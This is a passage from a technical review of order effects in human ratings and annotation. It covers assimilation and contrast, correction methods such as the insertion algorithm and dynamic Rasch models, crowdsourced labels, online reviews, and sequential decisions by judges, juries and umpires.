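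Mozer and colleagues' results for dot gaps are compatible with this. If their error is a root-mean-square error, a 5% reduction removes about 10% of the error variance. The dots and the ellipses are also very plain items, and the items within each set differ in essentially one respect. Pombo and colleagues attribute the pattern in their table to similarity, arguing that people have little reason to compare a picture of a dog with a picture of a building.

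The test can miss some order effects. An accidental error on the previous item is different each time, so if it carries over to the next rating, it adds to the change in both orders. The researchers worried instead that assimilation and contrast might cancel out and leave the variance unchanged. To check, they predicted each rating in the new order from the previous rating and the previous item's original rating. For sunsets, a previous rating one point higher went with a current rating 0.12 higher, although the order had made no difference to the variance. For ellipses, the figure was 0.22, and the previous item's original rating had a weight of −0.09. The researchers interpret the negative weight as contrast, but carried-over errors could also explain it. For the varied pictures, neither effect was significant.

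A queue of replies to unrelated prompts looks more like the varied pictures, and a batch of ten replies to one prompt looks more like the fashion shoot. If the comparison holds for text, decontamination would be worth trying on the batch, but there might be almost nothing to correct in the queue. A team could check this with a few dozen raters and the same design before writing a correction algorithm.

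### One rule for everybody

I³ estimates a single contamination process for all raters. This is practical because one person rarely gives enough ratings to estimate several weights reliably, but raters may differ in how earlier items affect them. If the typical rater assimilates by 0.2 of a point after a very good item, the algorithm subtracts 0.2 from everyone's next rating. For a rater who contrasts by 0.1, this turns a rating that was 0.1 too low into one that is 0.3 too low. If half the raters assimilate and half contrast by the same amount, the shared estimate will be close to zero, and the analyst may conclude that there is no order effect.

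Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let the effect vary. Their model belongs to a family that psychologists use for examinations and clinical assessments, in which the probability of each score depends on the quality of the item and the severity of the rater. They add a term for the previous item:

average extra severity towards item n = ρ × uₙ₋₁

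Each rater has a separate ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ for carried-over errors. A positive value means the rater is harsher after a good item (contrast), and a negative value means assimilation. The model also allows raters to become better or worse at telling items apart as they rate more of them.

The researchers applied the method to smells. They randomly selected 100 of the 863 people who had each rated ten odours at home, and combined the scales for pleasant, warm, familiar and edible into a measure of attractiveness. With only ten odours per person, the estimates of ρ for individual raters were very uncertain. Some were above 1 or below −1, which would be a huge effect, but even their 95% intervals included zero.

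The model with order effects predicted the ratings slightly better than the same model without them. It scored 9,646.0 against 9,659.8 on WAIC, a measure of expected predictive accuracy on which lower is better. Allowing for differences in how particular odours were rated on particular scales, and in how particular raters responded to particular odours, had improved the score by about 1,500. The influence of the previous odour can't account for all of the small gain, because the model with order effects also allowed discrimination between odours to change over the sequence. That change was clearer than the anchoring effects, with raters discriminating better as they gained practice and peaking around the eighth or ninth odour.

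Here the analyst needs no repeated items, because many people rated the same odour after different ones. However, the analyst must assume that each odour has one underlying attractiveness, from which individual raters depart at random. I³ does not require this assumption about taste, but it does require the assumption that order effects contaminate everyone's ratings in the same way. With a few repeats for each rater and several raters for each item, an analyst could relax both assumptions to some extent.

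### Ratings that people give outside experiments

Designers of recommendation systems faced a version of this problem earlier. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed over 100 million film ratings from Netflix customers and noted that a rating should be read relative to others given in the same short period. The basic prediction adds the film's and the customer's usual deviations to the overall average rating. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is usually rated 0.5 above it and Joe, a critical customer, usually rates films 0.3 below it, so Joe's predicted rating of *Titanic* is 3.9.

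Koren then let the customer's deviation change over time, so that three stars could mean "neutral" one year and "disappointing" another. This handles drift and can account for a shift that affects a whole evening's ratings. It can't remove the influence of one film on the next within a day, because the model records only the day of each rating. Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight, but found that predictions were best without this. Old ratings still carried information about taste once the model allowed for changes in how people used the scale, which is an argument for correcting contaminated ratings rather than discarding them.

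Other methods correct for different sources of bias. *Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2018) models how other customers' ratings influence a reviewer who sees them before writing a review. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) assumes that people judge an item by its rank among those seen so far.

Progress from the laboratory to natural ratings has been slow. Eight years after the I³ paper, Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, looked for order effects in Yelp and Amazon reviews and called this a first step towards decontaminating them. They found patterns that looked like contrast but did not try to recover the underlying opinions.

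One obstacle is that reviewers choose what to review. As Vinson and colleagues point out, someone who has just had a terrible meal may pick the next restaurant more carefully and have a better meal there. The high rating would be accurate, and a decontamination algorithm that treated it as a contrast effect would wrongly lower it. Annotators don't usually choose their next item, so randomly ordered annotation data would be better for testing these methods than online reviews.

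## Correcting order effects in rankings and panels of raters

Iterated impression inference works only if the same person rates some items more than once. This is often impossible, as when a skating judge sees each performance only once. Without repeat ratings, an analyst can assume a specific rule for how a rater's scale develops and use it to recover a ranking from a single pass. If several people have rated overlapping sets of items, the analyst can instead compare the raters with each other.

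### Scores that depend on an item's rank so far

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Jingyan Wang and Ashwin Pananjady assume that raters judge each item only against the ones that came before it:

R = x(t, r) + error

Here t is the item's position in the sequence and r is its rank among the first t items, counting from the worst. The function x can take any form, as long as a higher rank at the same position gives a higher score. Scores also depend on rank in Parducci's range-frequency theory, but here the rank is only among the items seen so far.

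A rater like this will put some items in the wrong order even without random error, because the first item always gets the same score, x(1, 1), whether it is the best or the worst. Suppose four replies have true ranks 1, 3, 4 and 2, in the order the rater sees them, with 1 the worst. The last reply is better than the first, so a correct ranking requires x(4, 2) > x(1, 1). Now suppose the ranks are 4, 1, 2 and 3. The last reply is worse than the first, so a correct ranking requires x(4, 3) < x(1, 1). The two requirements can't both hold, because x(4, 3) is larger than x(4, 2).

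To correct the scores, the researchers use a more specific rule:

R = r / (t + 1) + error

An item that ranks r-th from the bottom among the t items seen so far gets a score of r / (t + 1), which lies between 0 and 1. The first item gets 1/2, the second gets 1/3 or 2/3, and by the hundredth the score is close to the item's true percentile. This method is sensible for a rater who wants to predict each item's final rank and considers all orders equally likely, because it minimizes the expected squared error.

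### Tests with circles

Wang and Pananjady tested the model on online workers, who saw circles one at a time. The workers estimated which of ten size bands each circle belonged in, from the smallest 10% of the whole set to the largest 10%. They knew how many circles to expect, could not change earlier answers and earned a bonus for accuracy.

In the main experiment, 240 workers rated five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The circles' average scores were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher. The rule gives every first item the same score, but the first circle's average score depended on its size. The workers had seen example shapes in the instructions and could guess that no circle would be larger than the screen.

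In another experiment, 25 workers rated the same five large circles twice in a row, in different random orders. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second. Another 25 workers rated five small circles first and then gave the large ones an average of 8.99. The researchers present the gap between 8.99 and 6.78 as evidence that scores are relative. However, workers were told to give relative scores, and the large circles belonged in higher bands when half the set was small. The fall from 7.94 to 6.78 is better evidence of an order effect, because the correct answers were the same both times.

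The last experiment used an order that should cause mistakes. Fifty workers saw circles with size ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, and only 10 of them correctly scored the last circle above the first, which was smaller. When the first and last circles swapped places, 49 of another 50 workers scored them in the right order. Poor memory explains only part of this. In the first group, 25 workers correctly remembered afterwards which of the two circles was larger, but 16 of them had not given it the higher score.

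### Inserting items into a ranking

For each item, the correction finds the rank that best explains its score at its position, then inserts the item into a list at that rank. The table shows this for four replies with true ranks 1, 3, 4 and 2, using invented scores that are each 0.03 to 0.05 too high.

| Reply | Score | Scores possible without error | Best rank | List so far, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
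| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 | A |
| B | 0.70 | 0.33, 0.67 | 2 | A, B |
| C | 0.80 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.45 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 2 | A, D, B, C |

The final list is correct, whereas ranking by raw scores would put D last. A was rated first, and its score of 0.55 is uninformative because the first item always gets about 0.50. D was rated fourth, where a score of 0.45 indicates a rank of second from the bottom.

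This is a least-squares estimate. Of the 24 possible orders, A, D, B, C gives predicted scores with the smallest total squared distance from the actual scores. The algorithm doesn't have to check all 24, because each rank affects only one term of the total and every combination of ranks gives a possible order. Its running time grows as n log n for n items, so it is fast even for long lists.

Random errors matter more later in the sequence. At position 4 the possible scores are 0.2 apart, so an error of less than 0.1 does no harm. At position 99 they are 0.01 apart, and an error of 0.1 can move an item about ten places.

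Wang and Pananjady prove that if the items come in random order and no score is off by more than δ, the average distance between an item's estimated and true places, as a fraction of the list's length, is at most a constant times δ. They also prove that, for small δ and long enough lists, every method has an average error of at least a smaller constant times δ. For an item at any given position, the error is at most a constant times δ log n, where n is the number of items, so early mistakes grow only slowly as later items arrive.

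Ranking by raw scores has no such guarantee. In a long list, the first item scores about 0.5 and ends up near the middle, which is on average about a quarter of the list away from its true place, however small the random errors are. The proofs don't give the values of the constants, so they don't help much in predicting the error in a particular contest.

### How often insertion beat the raw scores

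In simulations with errors of up to 0.1, insertion ranked items more accurately than raw scores at every list length tested. With lists of 100 items, its advantage was largest when errors were small. But the simulated scores came from the same rule that the algorithm assumes.

The algorithm's results were less impressive with the workers' scores. In the test of all 120 orders, ranking by raw scores worked well, while the algorithm over-corrected and did worse. The algorithm did better than raw scores in the other two experiments, but those used sequences designed to produce strong order effects. A randomly ordered labelling queue is more like the test of all 120 orders.

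The over-correction makes sense if the workers already had some idea of how large the circles would be. Wang and Pananjady allow for this by assuming the rater has already seen n₀ imaginary items, which changes the predicted score to r / (n₀ + t + 1). As n₀ grows, the corrected ranking approaches the raw one. With ten circles, the algorithm did badly at n₀ = 0 but did better than the raw scores at n₀ = 5 or 10.

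An analyst without a true ranking has no direct way to choose n₀. If two raters have seen the same sequence, the researchers suggest choosing a value that makes the raters' corrected rankings similar, but they have not tested this. They recommend using the algorithm alongside raw scores, for example to identify job candidates who deserve another look.

### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to compare students marked by different people, does not require a fixed rule about order. Leaving order aside at first, it predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of k instead of k − 1:

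log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = u − severity − difficulty − threshold

Here u is the quality of the item, which the model treats as the same for all raters. Each rater has a severity, each criterion (such as accuracy or coherence) has a difficulty, and each step from score k − 1 to k has a threshold. Suppose u is 1 and both difficulty and threshold are 0. A rater with severity 0 who is choosing between k − 1 and k gives k with probability 0.73, while a rater with severity 1 gives it with probability 0.5.

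The raters have to be linked by shared items. If one person rates only the first half of a dataset and another rates only the second half, low scores in the second half could come from a strict rater or from poor replies. Two raters do not need to rate the same items, as long as other raters connect them.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to summaries that 15 raters had scored for an early OpenAI study of human feedback. T5 had the highest average score among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and even above the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its scores from strict raters.

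This new ranking is uncertain. The researchers could not estimate a single model for all the systems, so they fitted a separate one to each system's summaries. Separate models do not automatically share a zero point, which makes comparisons between systems less secure. The researchers describe their results as a proof of concept.

The basic Rasch model gives the same estimates if the analyst shuffles the order of the ratings, so it can't correct for order effects, but it may help detect them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality they are trying to measure, not as a reason to adjust the model. One cause of a poor fit could be raters whose severity depends on the previous item.

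### Severity that changes from day to day

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives each rater a separate severity for each day. The model assumes that each day's severity is the previous day's plus a random change, and estimates how large those changes tend to be for each rater. Linking the days this way keeps a few unusual marks from looking like a sudden change in severity.

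Ten people marked 134 student essays over four days, each in their own random order. Most raters' severity hardly changed. The least stable rater's severity was −0.58, −0.94, −0.56 and −0.36 on the four days, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of about 1. Uto also told another rater to become stricter every day, and the model's estimate of that rater's severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

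Better estimates of severity don't necessarily make the quality estimates much better. In Uto's simulations with two raters per essay, linking one day's severity to the next day's reduced the error in estimated severity by 31%, but the error in estimated quality by only 3%. Adding a third rater to each essay reduced the error in estimated quality by 15%. For a team that mainly wants accurate scores, another rater may help more than a better model of drift. The model also treats severity as constant within a day, so it can't capture the influence of the previous essay.

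### Severity that depends on the previous item

The dynamic model that Mignemi and colleagues published in October 2026 does include the previous item, through ρ, the extra severity a rater shows after an item of quality 1. The full model also has a term for how well raters distinguish good items from bad ones, called discrimination:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = discrimination × (u − severity − difficulty − threshold)

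severity towards item n = usual severity + ρ × uₙ₋₁ + random bias

Discrimination is the product of three numbers, one each for the criterion, the rater and the position in the sequence. In the odour data, the number for position rose from about 0.86 at the start to 1.10 at its peak. Other things being equal, the same difference in quality changed the log-odds about 28% more at the peak than at the start.

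Each rater has a separate ρ, but all raters share the same curve for position. If half of them improve with practice while the other half get tired, the curve may be almost flat and fit neither group. The researchers say that estimating a curve for each rater would take many items and criteria.

They also derive a measure of agreement between two raters. It is the correlation between their evaluations of the same item after the model has removed their usual severity and their habits in using the scale. If quality has a variance of 1, the formula is:

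agreement = (1 + s × ρ₁ × ρ₂) / √((1 + ρ₁² + ω₁²) × (1 + ρ₂² + ω₂²))

The random biases of the two raters have variances ω₁² and ω₂². The value of s is 1 if both raters have just rated the same previous item, and 0 otherwise. If neither rater has seen a previous item, both values of ρ count as zero. The table gives the agreement for invented raters whose random biases have a variance of 0.5.

| Previous item | ρ₁ and ρ₂ | Agreement |
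|---|---|---|
| None for either rater | Any | 0.67 |
| Different for each rater | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.57 |
| The same for both raters | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 |
| The same for both raters | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.43 |

Two raters who show contrast after the same item agree more (0.71) than they would with no order effect (0.67), because their errors go in the same direction.

Agreement within the reported pairs of odour raters was between 0.28 and 0.41. In one pair, the two raters' estimated values of ρ had opposite signs. Their agreement was 0.37 when both smelled an odour first and 0.28 when both smelled it just after the same other odour. The formula predicts this pattern, but the uncertainty intervals largely overlapped.

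### What the dynamic model adds

Mignemi and colleagues also applied the model to an exam in which five raters assessed 30 dental students on 30 criteria. Two raters assessed everyone, and the other three assessed ten students each. The dynamic model fit better than the same model without order effects, with a WAIC of 2,269.3 against 2,293.5 (lower is better). But the dataset did not record the order in which the raters assessed the students, so the researchers used the order of the rows in the file. The estimates of ρ were all compatible with zero, too. The better fit is therefore not good evidence that assessing one student influenced the marks a rater gave the next.

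In a simulation, the true qualities are known, so we can measure how much the correction helps. The researchers simulated 30 students, each assessed by three of five raters, with ten datasets in each condition. The table gives the average error in estimated quality, on a scale where true quality has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

| Simulated students | Order effects in the data | Static model | Dynamic model |
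|---|---|---|---|
| One group | No | 0.709 | 0.744 |
| Two groups of different ability | No | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| One group | Yes | 0.885 | 0.751 |
| Two groups of different ability | Yes | 1.033 | 0.840 |

In simulations, correcting for order effects reduced the error by 15% to 19% when they existed and raised it by 2% to 5% when they did not. The simulated effects were very large, with ρ values of 1, −0.8 and 0.5 for three of the five raters. With ρ = 1, a student who follows someone one point above average loses a whole point on average. If order effects were smaller, correcting for them would help less, and the model's extra complexity could outweigh the benefit.

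Plain averages can also rank students well. In a simulated dataset without order effects, they were about as accurate as the dynamic model. In a simulated dataset with order effects and two groups of students, the averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true ranking, compared with 0.95 for the model.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the insertion algorithm and the dynamic Rasch model with iterated impression inference, which corrects ratings from trial to trial.

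| | Iterated impression inference | Insertion algorithm | Dynamic Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | One or more | One | Several, linked by shared items |
| Repeated ratings by one person | Essential | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Known order | Essential | Essential | Essential for every rater |
| Rule for order effects | Estimated, the same for everyone | Fixed, except for n₀ | Estimated for each rater |
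| Result | Each person's judgement of each item | One person's ranking | One quality score per item |

The insertion algorithm needs only one pass because its rule is almost completely fixed in advance, but the scores can't be used to detect whether that rule is wrong. The rule produces only contrast, so the correction increases the bias if the rater actually assimilates to recent replies. The algorithm also suits fine scales better than coarse ones, because it puts all the items in a strict order even if the rater gave half of them four stars and had no preference between them.

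The dynamic Rasch model can detect either assimilation or contrast, but only from the previous item. Its assumption that each item has one true quality is reasonable for factual accuracy but less so for humour. When two groups of raters have different tastes, the model treats part of their disagreement as bias and gives each item a single score that may suit neither group.

Adding raters doesn't help the Rasch model much if they all see the items in the same order and the order affects them all in the same way. Suppose a reply worth 1 always follows one worth 2, and every rater has ρ = 0.25. The previous reply then makes every rater 0.5 (0.25 × 2) stricter, and the ratings look almost exactly like those of a reply worth 0.5 from raters with no order effect. If each rater sees the items in a different order, the model can estimate ρ.

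## Order effects measured in text annotation, online reviews and official decisions

Most of the experiments with tones and dots used random sequences and had correct answers. Annotation projects often shuffle a batch of items once, then give it to several annotators in the same order. Combining their labels doesn't remove an order effect they all share.

### Yes/no labels and translation scores

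Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for order effects in four datasets of this kind. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label and a reference judgement of the current item:

Rₙ = β₀ + β₁Rₙ₋₁ + β₂ × reference + error

The reference was an expert's label or, for translations, the average score from at least 15 workers. β₁ is positive if workers tend to repeat themselves and negative if they tend to alternate.

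Two of the datasets had only two possible labels. In one task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. In the other, they decided which of two events had happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169 in the first task and −0.567 in the second. These coefficients apply to log-odds, so if a worker has a 50% chance of choosing a label when the previous item got the other label, the chance when the previous item got the same label is 46% in the first task and 36% in the second.

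Neither effect was statistically significant among all workers, and the second was positive (0.198). Some of these workers gave every item the same label, which hides any alternation by the others. The ten workers on each batch also labelled its items in the same order, so an item that most of them mislabelled produced several similar errors after the same previous item. A test that treats those errors as independent will overstate the evidence.

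Translation scores showed the opposite pattern. Workers given almost no instructions used a 100-point slider to score how well machine translations of Spanish news preserved the meaning. Mathur and colleagues standardised each worker's scores, so one unit is one standard deviation of that worker's scores. For reliable workers, β₁ was 0.030, which is assimilation, and β₂ was 0.741. The translation itself therefore mattered about 25 times as much as the previous score. For workers whose scores the project had rejected as careless, β₁ was 0.192.

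The reliable workers' β₁ also fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on a scale. The rejected workers showed no such improvement.

The 0.030 figure probably understates the effect, because the reference scores came from people who had seen the translations in the same order, so they include any shared shift. In a simpler comparison without the reference, the effect was larger, and translations that followed a high-quality one scored an average of 0.18 units higher than those that followed a low-quality one. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 units apart on average, so this difference corresponds to a slope of about 0.08.

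Averaging scores from fifteen workers per translation instead of five reduced the difference only from 0.14 to 0.12. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since there were only 12 batches of 100 items and better translations may have happened to follow good ones. But if the averaged scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, two groups of 400 would typically differ by only about 0.035 by chance.

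In the fourth dataset, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive the headlines were. Mathur and colleagues found no significant order effect among the workers who agreed most with the experts. Workers gave six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier rating. The dataset was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

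### Fewer hate-speech labels late in a batch

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied whether a tweet's position in a session affected how annotators labelled it. Their 908 annotators, all in the United States, each read 50 tweets and marked which contained hate speech and which contained offensive language. The project had randomly divided 3,000 tweets into 60 batches, and 15 people labelled each batch.

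Annotators labeled about 30% of tweets as hate speech and about 56% as offensive language. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet in a batch as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive language.

These results don't distinguish between fatigue and context, because everyone who labelled a batch saw its 50 tweets in the same order. If few people called the last tweet hateful, they may have been tired, the earlier tweets may have made it seem mild, or it may have been mild. The researchers could have tested these explanations by showing each person the tweets in a different order.

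The fixed order also makes the trend less certain than the reported standard errors suggest. They are about the size that 44,550 independent labels would give, but the 15 labels for each tweet are related. If labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The fall in hate-speech labels would then no longer be statistically significant, though the fall in offensive-language labels still would be.

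Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom is the most likely cause. One of their five versions of the task had 50 screens and the others had 100, but the extra screens made no clear difference. They conclude that the number of tweets matters more than the number of screens.

The arrangement of the questions had a larger effect than position. At the start of a batch, people labelled about 28% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 35% when they had already checked the whole batch for offensive language.

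Trends over a session can have causes other than fatigue. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023) analyses 386,109 decisions by US immigration judges on asylum requests and 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London. Decisions became more lenient later in the sequence, and the trend persisted across breaks, which should have reduced fatigue. The researchers suggest that people want to be, or appear, consistent, and may favour the side that is more likely to challenge a decision.

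Labels can also change between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, annotators could label an example as annoying. The items came in random order and included 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave 61 of the repeats the same label as before, and another gave 67 the same label. The second annotator found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but the rate was steady within each batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotators began the second, so knowledge of the results may also have affected the labels.

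### Contrast in ratings of texts

In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (2024), Toker, Sarne and Schler had people read customers' reviews of food and score how positive each one was, from 1 to 5. The researchers started some people with the three most positive reviews in a set of 20 and others with the two most negative. Average scores were lower after the positive start and higher after the negative one, which looks like a contrast effect. The averages were almost identical on two recruitment platforms.

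The choice of opening reviews may explain part of this result. They came from the same set of 20, so removing the three most positive makes the remaining reviews more negative on average. If the reported averages cover only those remaining reviews, they would differ even without an order effect.

Toker and colleagues also measured how far people's scores were from the average score each review got from a large group who rated the reviews in random order. This measure doesn't depend on which reviews remain. Among people who saw no special opening reviews, errors were 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five. Showing people three carefully chosen reviews first, and discarding those scores, reduced the average error on the rest from 0.58 to 0.47 points. (These figures exclude the error that is unavoidable when people can give only whole numbers.) Three random reviews reduced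 it to 0.54, so some of the benefit came from warming up. The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the researchers kept adding participants until the differences were statistically significant.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, one annotator noticed a contrast effect in a second round of scoring, four months after the first. The annotator suspected that, after a run of subjective texts, they had unconsciously looked for signs of objectivity.

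Two annotators scored 250 texts again in that round. Their new scores correlated at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores, but at 0.68 with each other's. Context might explain some of the changes, but how the researchers chose the texts probably explains more. They had selected 220 of the texts because one annotator's first score was more than 50 points, on a 100-point scale, from the average of the other two. Scores that extreme tend to be less extreme the second time. A 50-point disagreement is also far larger than the order effects measured in other annotation work.

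### Apparent contrast on Yelp and Amazon

Vinson and colleagues analysed 2.2 million Yelp ratings of businesses and 4.6 million Amazon ratings of films and television. They subtracted the average of the reviewer's other ratings from each rating, then predicted the result from the previous rating. On both sites, each extra star on one review was associated with a rating about 0.16 stars lower on the next. This difference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.09 stars two reviews later, and to at most 0.03 stars seven reviews later.

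This looks like contrast, but centring alone creates a false slope of −1/(T − 1) for a reviewer with T independent ratings. Such a reviewer supplies T − 1 pairs of successive ratings, so the false slopes from one person always add up to −1. For the whole dataset, this gives:

false slope = −(reviewers with at least two ratings) / (pairs of successive ratings)

The published counts allow a rough estimate. Each reviewer with at least two ratings contributes one more pair at lag 1 than at lag 2, so subtracting the lag 2 total from the lag 1 total gives the number of these reviewers.

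| | Reviewers with at least two ratings | Successive pairs | False slope expected | Slope reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | about 250,000 | 1.65 million | −0.15 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Amazon | about 600,000 | 2.5 million | −0.24 | −0.16 |

The estimates use rounded counts and assume that reviewers are equally generous on average. If some are more generous than others, the false slope will be weaker, but it could still account for most or all of the apparent contrast.

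It also explains why the effect fades as reviews get further apart in the sequence. Ratings seven reviews apart can only come from people with at least eight reviews, for whom −1/(T − 1) is small. The same explanation fits Vinson and colleagues' finding that a one-star review raised the next rating more than a five-star review lowered it. The average Yelp rating was 3.76, so one star is much further from the average than five.

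Vinson and colleagues used a shuffled baseline to check that they were not seeing regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones. The slope in the baseline was zero, but this doesn't rule out the centring problem. Suppose the shuffle matches each rating with a random one from the same reviewer, possibly itself. If ratings have variance σ², a rating matched with itself contributes a covariance of σ², and one matched with a different rating contributes −σ²/(T − 1). The average is:

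(1/T) × σ² − ((T − 1)/T) × σ²/(T − 1) = 0

Matching ratings with those of other reviewers would also give zero. The baseline therefore rules out only explanations that would apply to any random pair of ratings, such as the large number of four- and five-star reviews on these sites. A better test would shuffle each reviewer's ratings and repeat the analysis, using the rating just before each one in the new order. If the slope stayed at about −0.16, order could not be the cause.

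### The gambler's fallacy

People can also alternate between answers without comparing the items. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next time, even when the outcomes are independent, as with coin tosses.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, model this belief with an imaginary urn. Suppose a judge thinks half of all cases deserve a yes, and treats the cases as balls drawn without replacement from an urn of ten, five of them marked "yes". After one yes, four of the nine remaining balls are marked "yes", so the judge puts the chance of another yes at 44%. After two, the chance is three in eight, or 38%. The judge combines this expectation with the evidence in the next case, so it matters most when the evidence is unclear.

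Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in three kinds of decision. The table shows how many percentage points less likely a yes was when the previous decision was also a yes.

| Decision | Who decided | Fall after a yes | Larger fall in some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum | 357 US judges, 150,357 decisions | 0.5 | 3.3 for judges without extreme grant rates, when a case of the same type came earlier that day |
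| Approving a loan | Indian loan officers in an experiment | 8 when pay did not depend on accuracy | 23 for officers who approved 30% to 70% of loans |
| Calling a strike in baseball | 127 umpires, 1.5 million pitches | 0.9 | 2.1 after two strikes, with no swings in between |

The umpires provide the best evidence, because cameras recorded where each ball went. An umpire should call a strike if the batter doesn't swing and the ball passes through a defined zone. The researchers controlled for the ball's position, so any remaining influence of the previous call is a mistake. This influence was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones. It was at least as strong when the previous call had been obvious as when it had been doubtful, so umpires were not mainly making up for calls they regretted.

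The loan officers judged six old applications per session, and the researchers knew whether each loan had gone well. Most sessions contained four good loans and two bad ones, so the next loan had a three in five chance of being good after a good loan and a four in five chance after a bad one. Some alternation would therefore have been correct. However, the officers did not know about this mix, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the true quality of the current loan.

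The 8-point effect among loan officers appeared when they received the same amount for approving any loan, good or bad. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect across all officers was no longer distinguishable from zero, but officers with moderate approval rates still showed a fall of about 5 points.

Nobody knows the correct decision in the asylum cases. But courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges heard them in the order they arrived, so a strong application was not especially likely to follow a weak one. The effect was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality, and it was smaller for experienced judges.

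The asylum estimates don't have the centring problem of the Yelp analysis, because Chen and colleagues included each judge's average from other cases as a separate term in the regression instead of subtracting it. They also held constant the number of grants in the judge's last five decisions. The estimate is therefore the difference between decisions that follow a grant and decisions that follow a denial when the number of grants in the last five is the same, not the total effect of granting asylum in the previous case.

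The gambler's fallacy and contrast are hard to tell apart. Under the fallacy, a judge expects a weaker case before reading it, whereas under contrast the judge reads the case and finds it weak compared with the previous one. If contrast were the cause, approving an outstanding application should affect the next decision more than approving an adequate one. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for the decision on it. But their measures of quality were imperfect, and umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike than after a less obvious one. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy but don't rule out contrast. Either could also explain the alternating labels that Mathur and colleagues found.

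### Interviews, juries and sentences

Job and scholarship interviews provide clearer evidence of contrast. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025) used data from admission and hiring processes that assigned candidates to evaluators and time slots almost at random. Candidates received lower assessments when the other candidates their evaluator saw were better. The previous candidate had the most influence, and the correlation between an evaluator's successive votes was as strong as −40%.

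An earlier version of *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* covers more than 30,000 assessments for a German programme of study grants. The previous candidate influenced an assessment about three times as much as any other candidate did. Range-frequency theory gives the previous item no special role, so it explains only part of this result.

Other legal decisions show assimilation. In *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making*, Hjalmarsson and Bindler studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at London's Old Bailey in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A guilty verdict raised the same jury's chance of convicting the next defendant by 6.7% to 14.1%. The analysis gave each jury its own baseline to allow for differences between juries. This method tends to create false contrast, so it can't explain the assimilation.

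Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, found that judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave 13% longer sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. A simple contrast effect would have made later crimes seem less serious and so shortened the sentences. The increase was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and in the severity of the charge.

### Why directions differ, and how large the effects are

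The labels people can use probably explain part of the difference between tasks. People given a slider and few instructions may start from their last score and not move far enough from it. This would explain the assimilation in the translation scores, and why it weakened as workers got used to the scale. When there are only two labels, people may have an idea of how often each should occur and start to expect a change. A borderline item can also seem to belong to the opposite category from a clear example just before it, as in the experiments on sorting tones.

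The number of labels can't fully explain the direction of the order effect. Juries chose between two verdicts and tended to repeat them, while the sentiment scores, on a five-point scale, seemed to show contrast. Similarity between consecutive cases doesn't determine the direction either, since it strengthened alternation in asylum decisions but assimilation in criminal sentences.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies measured. Mathur and colleagues estimated the effect of a worker's previous score, while Toker and colleagues changed the previous items. The previous score and the previous item can shift the same person's rating in opposite directions, as they seemed to in the loudness experiments. None of these studies varied the type of label while keeping the items and their order the same, which would be a more direct test.

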